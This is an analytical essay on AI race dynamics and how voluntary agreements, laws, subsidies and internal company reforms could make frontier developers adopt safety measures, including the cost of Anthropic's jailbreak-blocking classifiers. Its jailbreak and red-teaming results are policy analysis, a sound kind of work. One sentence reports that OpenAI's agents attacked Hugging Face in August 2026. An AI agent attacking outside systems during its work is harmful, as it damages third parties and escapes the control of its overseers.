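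There is some evidence for this. Other companies copied Anthropic's safety framework, and OpenAI promised to match its offer to outside evaluators within days. But frameworks and evaluators don't stop a company from releasing products, and no other company made a lasting version of the promise to pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi also thinks that applicants may praise whatever they expect Anthropic wants to hear, which would give rivals an inflated idea of what recruits value.

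OpenAI's reply, *People must remain in control of the future*, appeared a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would raise the limits as safety methods improve, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that such figures are hard to compare between companies.

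According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's essays is that OpenAI wants developers to agree on the limits, while Anthropic wants a law. OpenAI doesn't say who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that ignored them. In its essay, OpenAI says it suspended training of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and argues that a developer that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same.

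The two proposals suit different kinds of race. OpenAI describes a stag hunt, in which shared standards might be enough if the common measure worked. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because he thinks a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. Mandatory compliance is the right remedy for a prisoner's dilemma or for a developer that races willingly. OpenAI may sincerely see the situation as a stag hunt, or it may prefer standards without penalties because they would constrain it less. It could show which by saying whether it would accept its own limits as law.

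### What existing laws compel

California, New York and the European Union already have binding rules for the developers of the most capable models. This is how they stand in December 2026:

| Law | What it compels | In force from | Largest fine | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
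| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test the model, assess and reduce severe risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not directly, but the European Commission can restrict a model or take it off the EU market |

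Williams and Freund trace all three laws partly to the safety frameworks that companies had begun to publish voluntarily. Anthropic's framework may therefore have been more useful as a model for legislators than as a restraint on Anthropic.

SB 53 legally requires a company to keep its promises, but the company still writes them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself by citing wording it had chosen. A company may also revise its promises if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause exactly as it did, even if SB 53 had been in force from the start. A developer that expects fines for breaking its framework also has a reason to promise less.

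Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi takes this as proof that companies will give the government one version and keep another "for real". A kinder explanation is that the separation lets Anthropic set ambitious goals in its own policy without risking a fine for missing them. Either way, the legal document is likely to be less demanding.

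Both American fines are far below the $80 million that the developer in the worked example gained by cheating. If that developer had worldwide sales of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which would deter cheating if the chance of receiving it were above about 13 percent. That condition is still hard to meet, because the Commission has to find the breach, prove it, and be willing to impose the maximum on a company whose products Europeans use every day.

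The EU can take a model off the market, which goes further than anything in the American laws because the developer could lose customers. But this power applies only to models on sale in Europe. A developer could still train its next model in the United States and use it there for research, and Amodei is most worried about AI systems that speed up research inside a company.

The transparency rules help with detection. Williams and Freund note that SB 53 requires developers to report on catastrophic risk every quarter. A stricter agreement or law would need this information anyway, and legislators can more easily add a limit on speed once companies are used to reporting. A reformer trying to reduce race pressure should treat such a law as preparation for a remedy.

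The limits on speed have only been proposed. Amodei's proposal would apply only to frontier companies. Besides the waiting period, it would let regulators block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching progress in safety. An expert agency would set the thresholds, and his essay gives no values for them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a stricter bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI.

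Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have shown interest in a bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it. A federal mandate may therefore be years away.

### Laws that go out of date

Karnofsky warned in 2024 that regulation could come too early. The science of managing AI risk was so new that a detailed law might force companies to follow practices that later proved useless and take away their freedom to find better ones. Anthropic's own policy is good evidence for this. By early 2026, the company was on its fifth version, having redefined the threshold for AI that automates research and removed nuclear and radiological risks from the list. A legislature that had copied the 2023 text into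 law would probably not have updated it as quickly.

The usual reply is that a law can settle who must act and leave the details open to revision. SB 53 does this by letting companies write their own frameworks, and Amodei would do it by having an agency set the thresholds. A developer that controls the revisions can weaken a requirement as soon as it becomes expensive. An agency has less reason to do so, but it needs people who understand the models, and companies can pay those people far more.

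Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A law that names a particular biology test stops being useful once every model passes that test. A 60-day wait before a new model may work on its successor doesn't depend on the quality of any test, although someone still has to define which models count as new. Where the science is unsettled, legislators would do better to require waiting periods, reporting and access for inspectors than to list approved techniques.

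A related suspicion is that the leading companies will write the rules to suit themselves. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News reports that one of its lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Comparing a company's essays with the text its lobbyists bring to Congress can help show where it stands.

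### Foreign rivals

An American law doesn't bind developers in China, and Trump has cited the risk of losing the lead to argue for light rules. If this objection is right, q can never reach 1, and careful American companies will lose to careless foreign ones.

A rule can work without covering every developer, though. In the worked example, binding a little over half of the rivals was enough. In Gan's model, a common rule would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe even if only two of the three developers followed it. A country can also require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell in its market, as the EU does. This has little effect on a rival that mainly wants to sell at home or serve its own government.

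Amodei's reply is to slow China down as well. He wants Congress to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centers remotely, and protect American models from theft. A longer lead would give American companies time to be careful. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also describes domestic regulation as a reasonable first step, although the group's earlier plan put an international agreement first.

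The reply has a weakness that appears in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where the winner's safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals. If export controls doubled the American lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and enmity stayed at 0.4, safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. If the controls also doubled enmity to 0.8, safety would stay at 0.25.

Some increase in enmity is likely. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so the calculation can't show whether export controls would help overall. But it is a reason to judge them together with the offer that accompanies them. China has more reason to accept a limit on speed if it also binds American companies and if Chinese inspectors can check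 it.

The argument about foreign rivals also applies only to measures that would slow a company down. A company that cites competition from China to justify not filtering sexualized images of real people probably has another reason for refusing.

### Choosing between an agreement and a mandate

A voluntary agreement is much faster than a law. The signatories of the White House Accord had three months between signing it and their first deadline, while New York's law takes effect about a year after the governor signed it. Companies can also correct an agreement without waiting for a legislature. These are strong reasons to use an agreement when the danger is close, there are few companies, and each would be careful if it could see that the others were.

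Speed is a poor reason to choose an agreement when each company would gain by breaking it. Such an agreement may even do harm, because companies that keep it lose business to those that break it, and politicians can cite it as a reason to reject a proposed law. It is too early to tell whether the accord will have that effect, but Trump's enthusiasm for it and his opposition to regulation are reasons to watch for it.

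Reformers often don't know in advance which kind of race the developers are in, but an agreement with specific enough terms can help them find out. The accord's deadlines will be a mild test. If a company hasn't hired an auditor by the end of December, it will have publicly failed to do something easy, and a law with penalties would be the obvious next step. If all six companies meet the deadlines, the result will be harder to interpret, because hiring an auditor gives up almost nothing to a rival. A better test would be for the auditor to ask a company to delay an important release.

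Reformers who can get only a voluntary agreement now should write it so that a legislature could copy it into law later. It should specify the safety measure, the companies it covers, who checks compliance and what counts as evidence of a breach, and leave only the penalty for the legislature to add. It should also have an end date, after which the companies must either renew it publicly or explain why they won't.

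## Cheaper methods and subsidies for costly measures

A developer that accepts the danger and worries little about rivals may still leave a safety measure unused because of the safety tax. That tax has several parts, and reducing one helps only if that part is what stops the developer from adopting the measure.

### The parts of the safety tax

| Part | What makes it larger | What can reduce it |
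|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More requests from users | More efficient methods, donated computing power |
| Delay | A product that would earn more each week | Testing early versions of a model, running tests side by side, booking testers in advance |
| Wrongly refused customers | More requests, and customers who can easily switch | More accurate filters, exemptions for trusted users |
| Staff time | More measures to build and maintain | Shared tools, outside help |

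Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Constitutional Classifiers* that before a company can use a filter in a real product, the filter must be cheap to run, add little waiting time, let answers appear on screen as the model writes them, and rarely block legitimate users. Their list leaves out staff time, which is easy to overlook because it isn't on the computing bill. Karnofsky has described some of the work such filters created at Anthropic. Engineers had to build them into the product and rebuild them as they changed. Other employees answered complaints from blocked customers, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partner companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same filters.

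A subsidy won't help if it pays for something other than what keeps a developer from using a safety measure. A human uplift trial like the one by Hong and colleagues uses little computing power but takes eight weeks in a laboratory. Free computing power won't persuade a developer that is about to release a model to run such a trial, but a funder might persuade it by keeping a laboratory ready and recruiting participants in advance.

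### What Anthropic's filters cost

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trained to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the filters should allow and block. Anthropic has a language model write examples of both, then trains the filters on them.

An early prototype of the filter blocked attacks well but also refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. In automated tests, a model with this version refused more than 95 percent of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14 percent without the filter. The filter increased the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model for users by 23.7 percent.

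A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that needs much less computation. Most of the reduction came from giving every conversation a quick check and sending only the suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent, to a larger filter. The quick check is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. For one openly available model, the paper estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate filter model would need about 8 billion.

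The researchers also paid testers to look for serious weaknesses, which they defined as methods that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons:

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One larger filter that reads the request and the answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
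| Quick check by a small filter, then a larger filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Quick check by a probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in protection. The four rates of serious weaknesses are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, and the tests used different main models and partly different questions. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with the roughly four they would have found at the oldest system's rate. That suggests an improvement over the oldest system, but it can't show that the probe made the filter any safer than the two intermediate versions.

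Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 percent to the computation used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less computation, since the larger filter needs about the same amount whichever model it guards. The paper also reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of requests. But the drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073 percent refusal rate of the previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

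### The same filters in dollars

To convert these figures into money, suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on inference and earns $2 billion from the requests it serves. For each wrongly refused request, the developer loses the revenue from that request, plus four times as much from annoyed users who leave for rivals. A team of 20 people costs $20 million a year. Only the percentages come from Anthropic, and the example treats every refusal as wrongful, although some blocked requests were surely dangerous.

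| Yearly cost | 2025 filter | 2026 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (23.7% and 1%) | $237 million | $10 million |
| Revenue from refused requests (0.38% and 0.05%) | $7.6 million | $1 million |
| Customers who leave for rivals | $30.4 million | $4 million |
| Staff time | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total | $295 million | $35 million |

In the earlier worked example, the developer expected a safety measure to save it $100 million. If the filter saved as much, the developer would refuse the 2025 version even under a rule that bound every rival. Such a rule could remove only the $30.4 million it loses to them, and the remaining cost would still exceed the saving. It would adopt the 2026 version without any rule or agreement. A decision-maker would also need much less persuading to adopt the cheaper version. With the same invented loss of $10 billion and a filter that halves the risk,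 the 2025 version is worth adopting only if the decision-maker puts the chance of harm above 5.9 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for the 2026 version.

Anthropic started using such filters well before the cheap version existed, partly because its safety framework required strong protection. A developer can therefore accept a high safety tax if it cares enough about the harm or if its leaders have made a public promise.

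The computing cost fell by 96 percent, but the total fell by only 88 percent because the staff cost did not change. Staff time is now more than half of the total, and making the computation free would save only another $10 million. The imbalance is worse for a small company. If its inference bill were $20 million, the computing cost would be $200,000, but a team of 20 would cost as much as the entire inference bill. Such a company needs shared tools or outside help more than a better probe.

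The table also assumes that the filter doesn't delay a release. If a new model would earn $20 million a week and the developer had to wait two weeks for the filter, the delay would cost $40 million, more than everything else in the right-hand column. The remedy would then be to start work on the filter earlier.

### Whether other developers copied the filters

No public evidence shows that the lower compute requirement led other developers to adopt such filters. OpenAI was already using a similar system, which ran a quick check for sensitive topics and then a filter that used more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite that system as related work, so it can't have been a response to their paper. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, came out in the same month as their paper. It cites earlier Anthropic research on low-compute filters that reuse a model's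 internal computations, so the idea had spread between companies, but Google's researchers were working on probes before Anthropic announced the 1 percent figure.

Both companies were already investing in protection against weapons misuse, so their example is weak evidence of whether cost was holding back other developers. Developers that had no comparable filter in 2025 would provide a better test. If one of them added a filter after January 2026 and described it in a safety report, cost may well have been what was stopping it. If it still had no filter a year later, the cost of computing power probably wasn't the obstacle.

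Even then, copying the method takes work, because a probe reads the internal numbers of one model and each developer has to train its own. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper for security reasons. Sharing more of them would lower the staff cost for other companies, but it might help people who want to defeat the filters.

### Making safety measures cheap enough to copy

Lowering the safety tax for other companies is part of Karnofsky's case for working at Anthropic. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a strategy in which a leading developer tries a promising safety measure, finds and fixes everything that goes wrong, and then gets other companies to adopt the result. He gives the example of Constitutional Classifiers, which he says took a good deal of effort to get working at all and more to make cheap and practical.

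He compares this to solar power. Governments and companies spent heavily on research at first, and eventually solar panels could compete with coal on price. The comparison is too hopeful for most safety measures. A power company that doesn't care about the climate will still buy solar panels if they are the cheapest source of electricity. The cost of a weapons filter can approach zero, but the filter rarely earns its owner anything, so a developer that sees no danger has no reason to pay even 1 percent.

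Some safety measures pay for themselves. Karnofsky mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, which spread throughout the industry. He acknowledges that some critics don't count it as a safety success because it also made the products more useful. That objection matters when judging how much the method reduced risk, but the commercial benefit is the most useful detail for predicting what companies will copy.

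Where a measure still costs something, Karnofsky expects a little pressure to be enough. He compares this to a farm animal welfare campaign funded by Open Philanthropy, the foundation he used to run. Campaigners asked food companies to buy only cage-free eggs, and many quickly promised to because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. He estimated compliance with the pledges at about 50 percent, "maybe more". Wiblin pointed out that xAI had kept going despite repeated bad publicity about Grok. Karnofsky agreed that some companies would do less than others and thought AI companies were probably better prepared than food companies to ignore protests.

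A cheap measure also makes a mandate easier to pass. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care a lot about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, and are more willing to require something companies already do than something nobody has tried. The California, New York and EU laws, which grew partly out of companies' own safety frameworks, fit this pattern. A developer that shows it can run a filter for 1 percent of its computing bill removes a good argument against requiring one.

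Legislators shouldn't limit requirements to what developers already do. If they require only measures that are already cheap, developers have little reason to make expensive ones cheaper. A law could instead announce a requirement several years ahead, which would give developers a reason and the time to reduce the cost of meeting it.

Karnofsky concedes that the strategy depends on other companies adopting the measures. He told 80,000 Hours that if only Anthropic used them, rivals with models about as good would still pose the danger. He thinks it would help a lot if most leading developers took moderate precautions, because the side with more resources usually wins. That argument is harder to apply to weapons filters, because someone refused by four chatbots can try a fifth, and someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can leave the filter out. Karnofsky accepts that biological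 weapons could be an exception to his rule, although he notes that no such attack has yet happened on that scale. For this danger, voluntary adoption is therefore most useful as a step toward a rule that covers every serious provider.

### When cheaper computing power makes AI development riskier

A government or foundation can also lower costs directly by subsidizing a developer. Much depends on what the subsidy pays for, because a developer can use computing power to make its model safer or to make it more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

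performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive a developer is at each task, while α and β measure how much it gains from more computing power. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and a large θ means a high safety tax. "Safety" here is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 3 means odds of three to one, or a 75 percent chance. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance. The winner collects the prize only if there is no disaster, and a disaster hurts every developer.

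If the developers are identical, making computing power cheaper for all of them increases safety only when

θ < α/β

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a lower price leads each developer to use four times as much computing power for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 percent. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 29 percent, because the extra performance makes safety harder to achieve by more than the extra safety work offsets. In that case, a higher price for computing power would make development safer.

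A large enough subsidy for only one developer brings the chance of avoiding a disaster close to 100 percent, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse, because it intensifies the race without ending it. The model assumes that the developer wants only to win. A company that wanted the most capable system possible for its own sake might keep rushing after its rivals had fallen behind. A government that subsidized one developer would also, in effect, be choosing who controls the technology, a danger that the model leaves out.

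For subsidies of moderate size, the best recipient depends on how the developers differ:

| Difference between the developers | Better recipient in the model |
|---|---|
| One is better at producing performance, and θ is low | The less productive one, if any developer can cause a disaster |
| One is better at producing performance, and θ is fairly high | The more productive one |
| One thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does | The one that thinks it is harder, if only the winner can cause a disaster |
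| One thinks safety is only somewhat harder | Uncertain, and subsidizing the more careful one often reduces safety |
| One expects to lose more from a disaster | Often the one that expects to lose less |

When θ is fairly high, a subsidy for the more productive developer widens its lead and lets it spend more on safety. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap mainly pushes the one behind to cut corners on safety. In the example Jensen and colleagues plot, subsidizing neither developer is best at the highest values of θ.

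As the last row of the table shows, helping a worried developer can frighten its less worried rival into cutting corners, and the worried developer may be unable to make up for that. Helping the less worried developer reduces the pressure on it to cut corners, and the worried one still won't sacrifice much safety to keep up. So a funder can't assume that the company it trusts most is the best one to subsidize.

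These results are more useful as warnings than as a guide to picking companies. Jensen and colleagues checked them by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove them mathematically. Nobody has measured θ for real AI systems, and it probably differs between safety measures. The 2026 filter suggests a low value for blocking weapons requests, since it cost a small fraction of what it costs to run a very capable model. θ could be much higher for keeping control of systems more capable than people.

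The safest lesson is to pay for the safety measure rather than for computing power in general. But if a foundation pays $35 million for a filter that the developer would have bought anyway, the developer has $35 million more to spend on everything else, including more capable models. The foundation should therefore choose a measure that the developer has already declined, and pay only once the measure is running. It also needn't cover the whole cost, since a developer that expects the $35 million filter to save it $20 million would adopt it for a subsidy of a little over $15 million. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying a related bargain in which a developer gets cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety.

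### Careful developers falling behind

Some critics think that optional safety methods could increase the danger even if nobody misuses a subsidy. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the argument in four premises ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe):

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
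2. Careful developers improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful developers will adopt more new safety measures than reckless ones.

Suppose researchers keep showing that more safeguards are necessary, but no law requires them. Careful developers add the safeguards and slow down, while reckless developers skip them, move ahead, attract more investment, and use their better models to build the next ones. The leading developer is then more reckless than it would have been without these findings. The post concludes that safety funders should spend more on advocacy and policy, if necessary by taking money from research.

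The argument is coherent, but it depends on how much the measures slow a developer down. Suppose a developer uses as much computing power for research as for serving customers, takes the power for its filter out of research, and makes progress in proportion to the research computing power that remains. The 2025 filter would then cut its research by 23.7 percent and put it almost six months behind after two years, while the 2026 filter would put it about a week behind.

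If a lead compounds, as the first premise holds, a one-week difference could eventually grow. But a single good idea or a failed training run can easily shift the leading companies' relative positions by more than a week. The post makes a similar point about its middle scenario, in which developers that are only slightly more cautious than their rivals can still compete for the lead. It also lists cheaper safety testing among the reasons it could be wrong. As a measure's safety tax approaches zero, the second premise fails for that measure, and the argument's conclusion no longer follows.

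The post expresses doubt that this would fully rescue careful developers, because investors may avoid them anyway. Some of their costs are also unrelated to computing. The post cites the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the Defense Department. By its account, the label stopped federal contractors from using the company's products. Better filters would not lower that cost. However, the post acknowledges that the leading developers had similar capabilities despite their differences on safety, and Karnofsky argues that a careful company recovers some of its costs by attracting better staff.

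The objection is therefore a reason to distinguish between kinds of safety research. A study showing that each release needs another long test adds to the burden on developers who take it seriously. Research that makes an existing test faster reduces that burden, and it also helps advocates because a cheap measure is easier to write into law. If funders don't expect new laws soon, they have good reason to favor the second kind. For measures that will stay expensive, such as a long pause, the post is right that a rule that binds all developers matters more than better techniques.

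### When developers trade safety for more risk

A safety measure can work as intended, cost almost nothing, and still fail to reduce overall danger if the developer responds by taking a risk it would otherwise have avoided. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes how this could happen. A developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster, so it accepts more risk than is good for society, but it still has a limit. If safety research brings the risk just below that limit, the developer releases a system it would have held back.

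For example, suppose a developer will release a model only if the chance of a disaster is below 5 percent. Its new model carries an 8 percent chance, so it doesn't release it. Then a new safety method halves the risk to 4 percent, and the developer releases the model. The chance of a disaster from the model has risen from zero to 4 percent. If the developer had been willing to accept 10 percent, it would have released the model either way, and the method would have cut the chance from 8 to 4 percent.

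So this kind of offsetting is most likely when a developer's own caution is holding it back. If a developer would go ahead regardless, a cheap safety measure is closer to a pure gain, provided the developer can be persuaded to use it. This reverses the usual advice to give new safety methods to the most careful company first.

Offsetting can be open and honest. Sharma and colleagues state openly that they want safeguards that "enable the wide deployment" of models with advanced scientific abilities. That may be a good trade, because such models can help with medicine as well as weapons, but it depends largely on the developer knowing how well the safeguard works. If the developer in the example thought the method had halved the risk when it had only reduced it from 8 to 7 percent, it would release a model that exceeded even the developer's own risk limit. *When is AI safety research harmful*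 adds that a developer may underestimate the danger because it has seen few serious accidents.

Developers can also respond gradually. In Gan's model, developers that had to spend more on safety also put more computing power into capability research, which offset part of the safety gain. Developers are most likely to respond this way when going faster is very profitable and the danger was their main reason for holding back.

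A funder can reduce the problem by asking the developer, before paying for a safety measure, what it plans to do once the measure works. If the developer plans to release a more capable model or drop another safeguard, the funder should compare the full plan with what the developer does now. The funder could also make its support conditional on the developer keeping its other safeguards, and have an outside tester confirm how well the new measure works before the developer relies on it.

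## Company reform for safety teams without power

Sometimes a developer's own employees know which safety measure is missing and how to build it, but can't get what they need from the company. They may lack computing power, time before a release, or a hearing from the people who decide. A subsidy won't help them if executives spend it on something else. Reformers have six main instruments for giving such employees more power, and executives have a way around each one:

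| Instrument | Shortage it addresses | How executives can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved computing budget | Computing power | Leave the amount or the schedule vague |
| Power to delay a release | Time | Decide that the rule doesn't apply to this release |
| Reporting line to the board | A hearing | Control what the board learns |
| Internal audit | A hearing, backed by records | Limit the audit to paperwork |
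| Protected channels for whistleblowers | A hearing when managers block the usual route | Dismiss the employee and give another reason |
| Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company | A hearing, sometimes a public one | Limit what the evaluators can see and publish |

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

The best-known reserved budget is the one OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). The company set up a team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. It dedicated 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to learning how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and gave itself four years to do it.

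Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* cites about six people familiar with the Superalignment team who say it never got close to that share. Executives reviewed the team's allocation every quarter and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarizes a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent.

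It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise could have meant 20 units a year for four years, or 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, a team that got 1 percent in its first year was still on schedule. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and expected other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work too. It has published no accounts that would show whether it kept the promise. A usable promise would state the number of chip-hours for each quarter and name someone outside the research leadership to check them.

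Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), Sutskever said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. He made no complaint like Leike's. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other groups.

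Kahn's sources thought only Sutskever had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. He stopped working at OpenAI after taking part in a failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, although another said it had existed from the start. A safety budget that depends on one person's reputation can disappear when that person leaves, so companies should attach the right to that budget to a position.

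Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that they wanted to focus on testing models under development and do less theoretical work on future ones. If they had come to doubt the team's research, their disbelief was part of the obstacle. A reserved budget would then have protected work they considered a poor use of chips, which would have given them a reason to abolish the budget.

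OpenAI has since built more formal safety institutions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in 2025, the company put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. But in less than a year, two heads of its catastrophic risk team had moved to other work, and OpenAI spread that team's tasks across the company.

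*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company introduced monitoring that increases its use of computing power by about 20 percent. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The 20 percent isn't comparable with the 2023 figure because they measure different things. OpenAI's leaders can evidently find computing power and time for safety when they want to, but there is no public evidence that its safety staff can get either without the leaders' support.

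### How Anthropic got its departments to cooperate

Holden Karnofsky has described a more successful promise at Anthropic. The company wanted its models to withstand jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) by people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Its filters needed work from many departments with different managers and other priorities, and some employees disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that, without a shared goal, some departments would have made an effort and others wouldn't. The protection would then have been weak, because an attacker needs only one gap.

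Anthropic had published the goal in its Responsible Scaling Policy and put a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of it. The officer met regularly with the departments and took part in decisions that might affect the filters. Everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance and could expect the dispute to reach senior management. Under the version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the officer also approved relevant training and release decisions and made sure the safety work had enough resources.

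Anthropic published a report explaining why it thought its safeguards were good enough. When employees later proposed loosening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This discouraged careless changes but still allowed sensible ones.

Karnofsky concluded from this experience that such a goal should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. An ambitious goal requires more than the company would have done anyway. A goal is achievable if the people who have to do the work think they can do it, so managers should ask them before publishing it. A robustly beneficial goal is one the company is unlikely to regret when circumstances change. To test this, the company can imagine situations in which it would rather have spent the effort on something else.

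Anthropic's goal for protecting its models from theft did worse on these tests. Some employees thought it required stopping even skilled colleagues with authorized access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders, and he believes the company would probably have met that looser standard without its most demanding new controls. He also worries that the effort drew attention away from many small, dull security improvements. Some later targets were so far out of reach that they distorted the company's assessments of its own models.

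Karnofsky advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, so this is an insider's account. Someone in a department that resented the extra work might describe it differently. The filters clearly exist, but it is uncertain how much the policy contributed to them. Karnofsky himself isn't sure that protection against this one kind of misuse deserved so much effort.

A reformer can still learn from how the two promises differed. OpenAI promised resources to a team whose failure wouldn't have held up any product. Anthropic promised a result, made one person responsible for it, and had said it would hold back a model that lacked the protection. Product managers who wanted to release the model therefore needed the filters too. But the same arrangement might not have saved OpenAI's Superalignment team, because Anthropic's leaders supported the goal throughout, and building a filter is far better understood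 than controlling AI systems smarter than people.

### Time, the board and a safe way to object

Most developers already have a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored at least 50 percent on this measure. But safety staff still lack time if the procedure lets them only advise, as OpenAI's does. One solution is to let the head of safety delay any release by two weeks unless the chief executive overrules the delay in writing and sends the reasons to the board. The power to impose a short delay may be more useful than a veto, because a head of safety who can only block a release may never dare to do it.

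A reporting line to the board helps a safety team when executives won't listen. OpenAI has one of the strongest formal arrangements, since a committee of its board can demand reports and reverse management's decisions. But directors need complete information to use these powers well, and according to daily.dev's summary of the New Yorker investigation, board members found the internal safety reviews of GPT-4 incomplete. The head of safety should therefore be able to send documents to the board and meet it without other executives present. The board committees that companies promised in the White House Accord could receive these documents and hold these meetings.

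Internal auditors can tell the board whether managers did what they promised. At OpenAI, an auditor could have compared the Superalignment team's quarterly allocation with the 20 percent promise and reported the gap within months. OpenAI's framework scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft's scored highest, at 50 percent, although Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether its auditors would examine the risks or only check compliance with procedures. An auditor who checked only procedures might confirm that a company held every required meeting but miss that its safety team had no chips.

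Employees also need a safe way to object when all these routes fail. Until 2024, OpenAI required people leaving the company to sign an agreement under which they could lose their vested shares for criticizing it or revealing that the agreement existed. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit documents.

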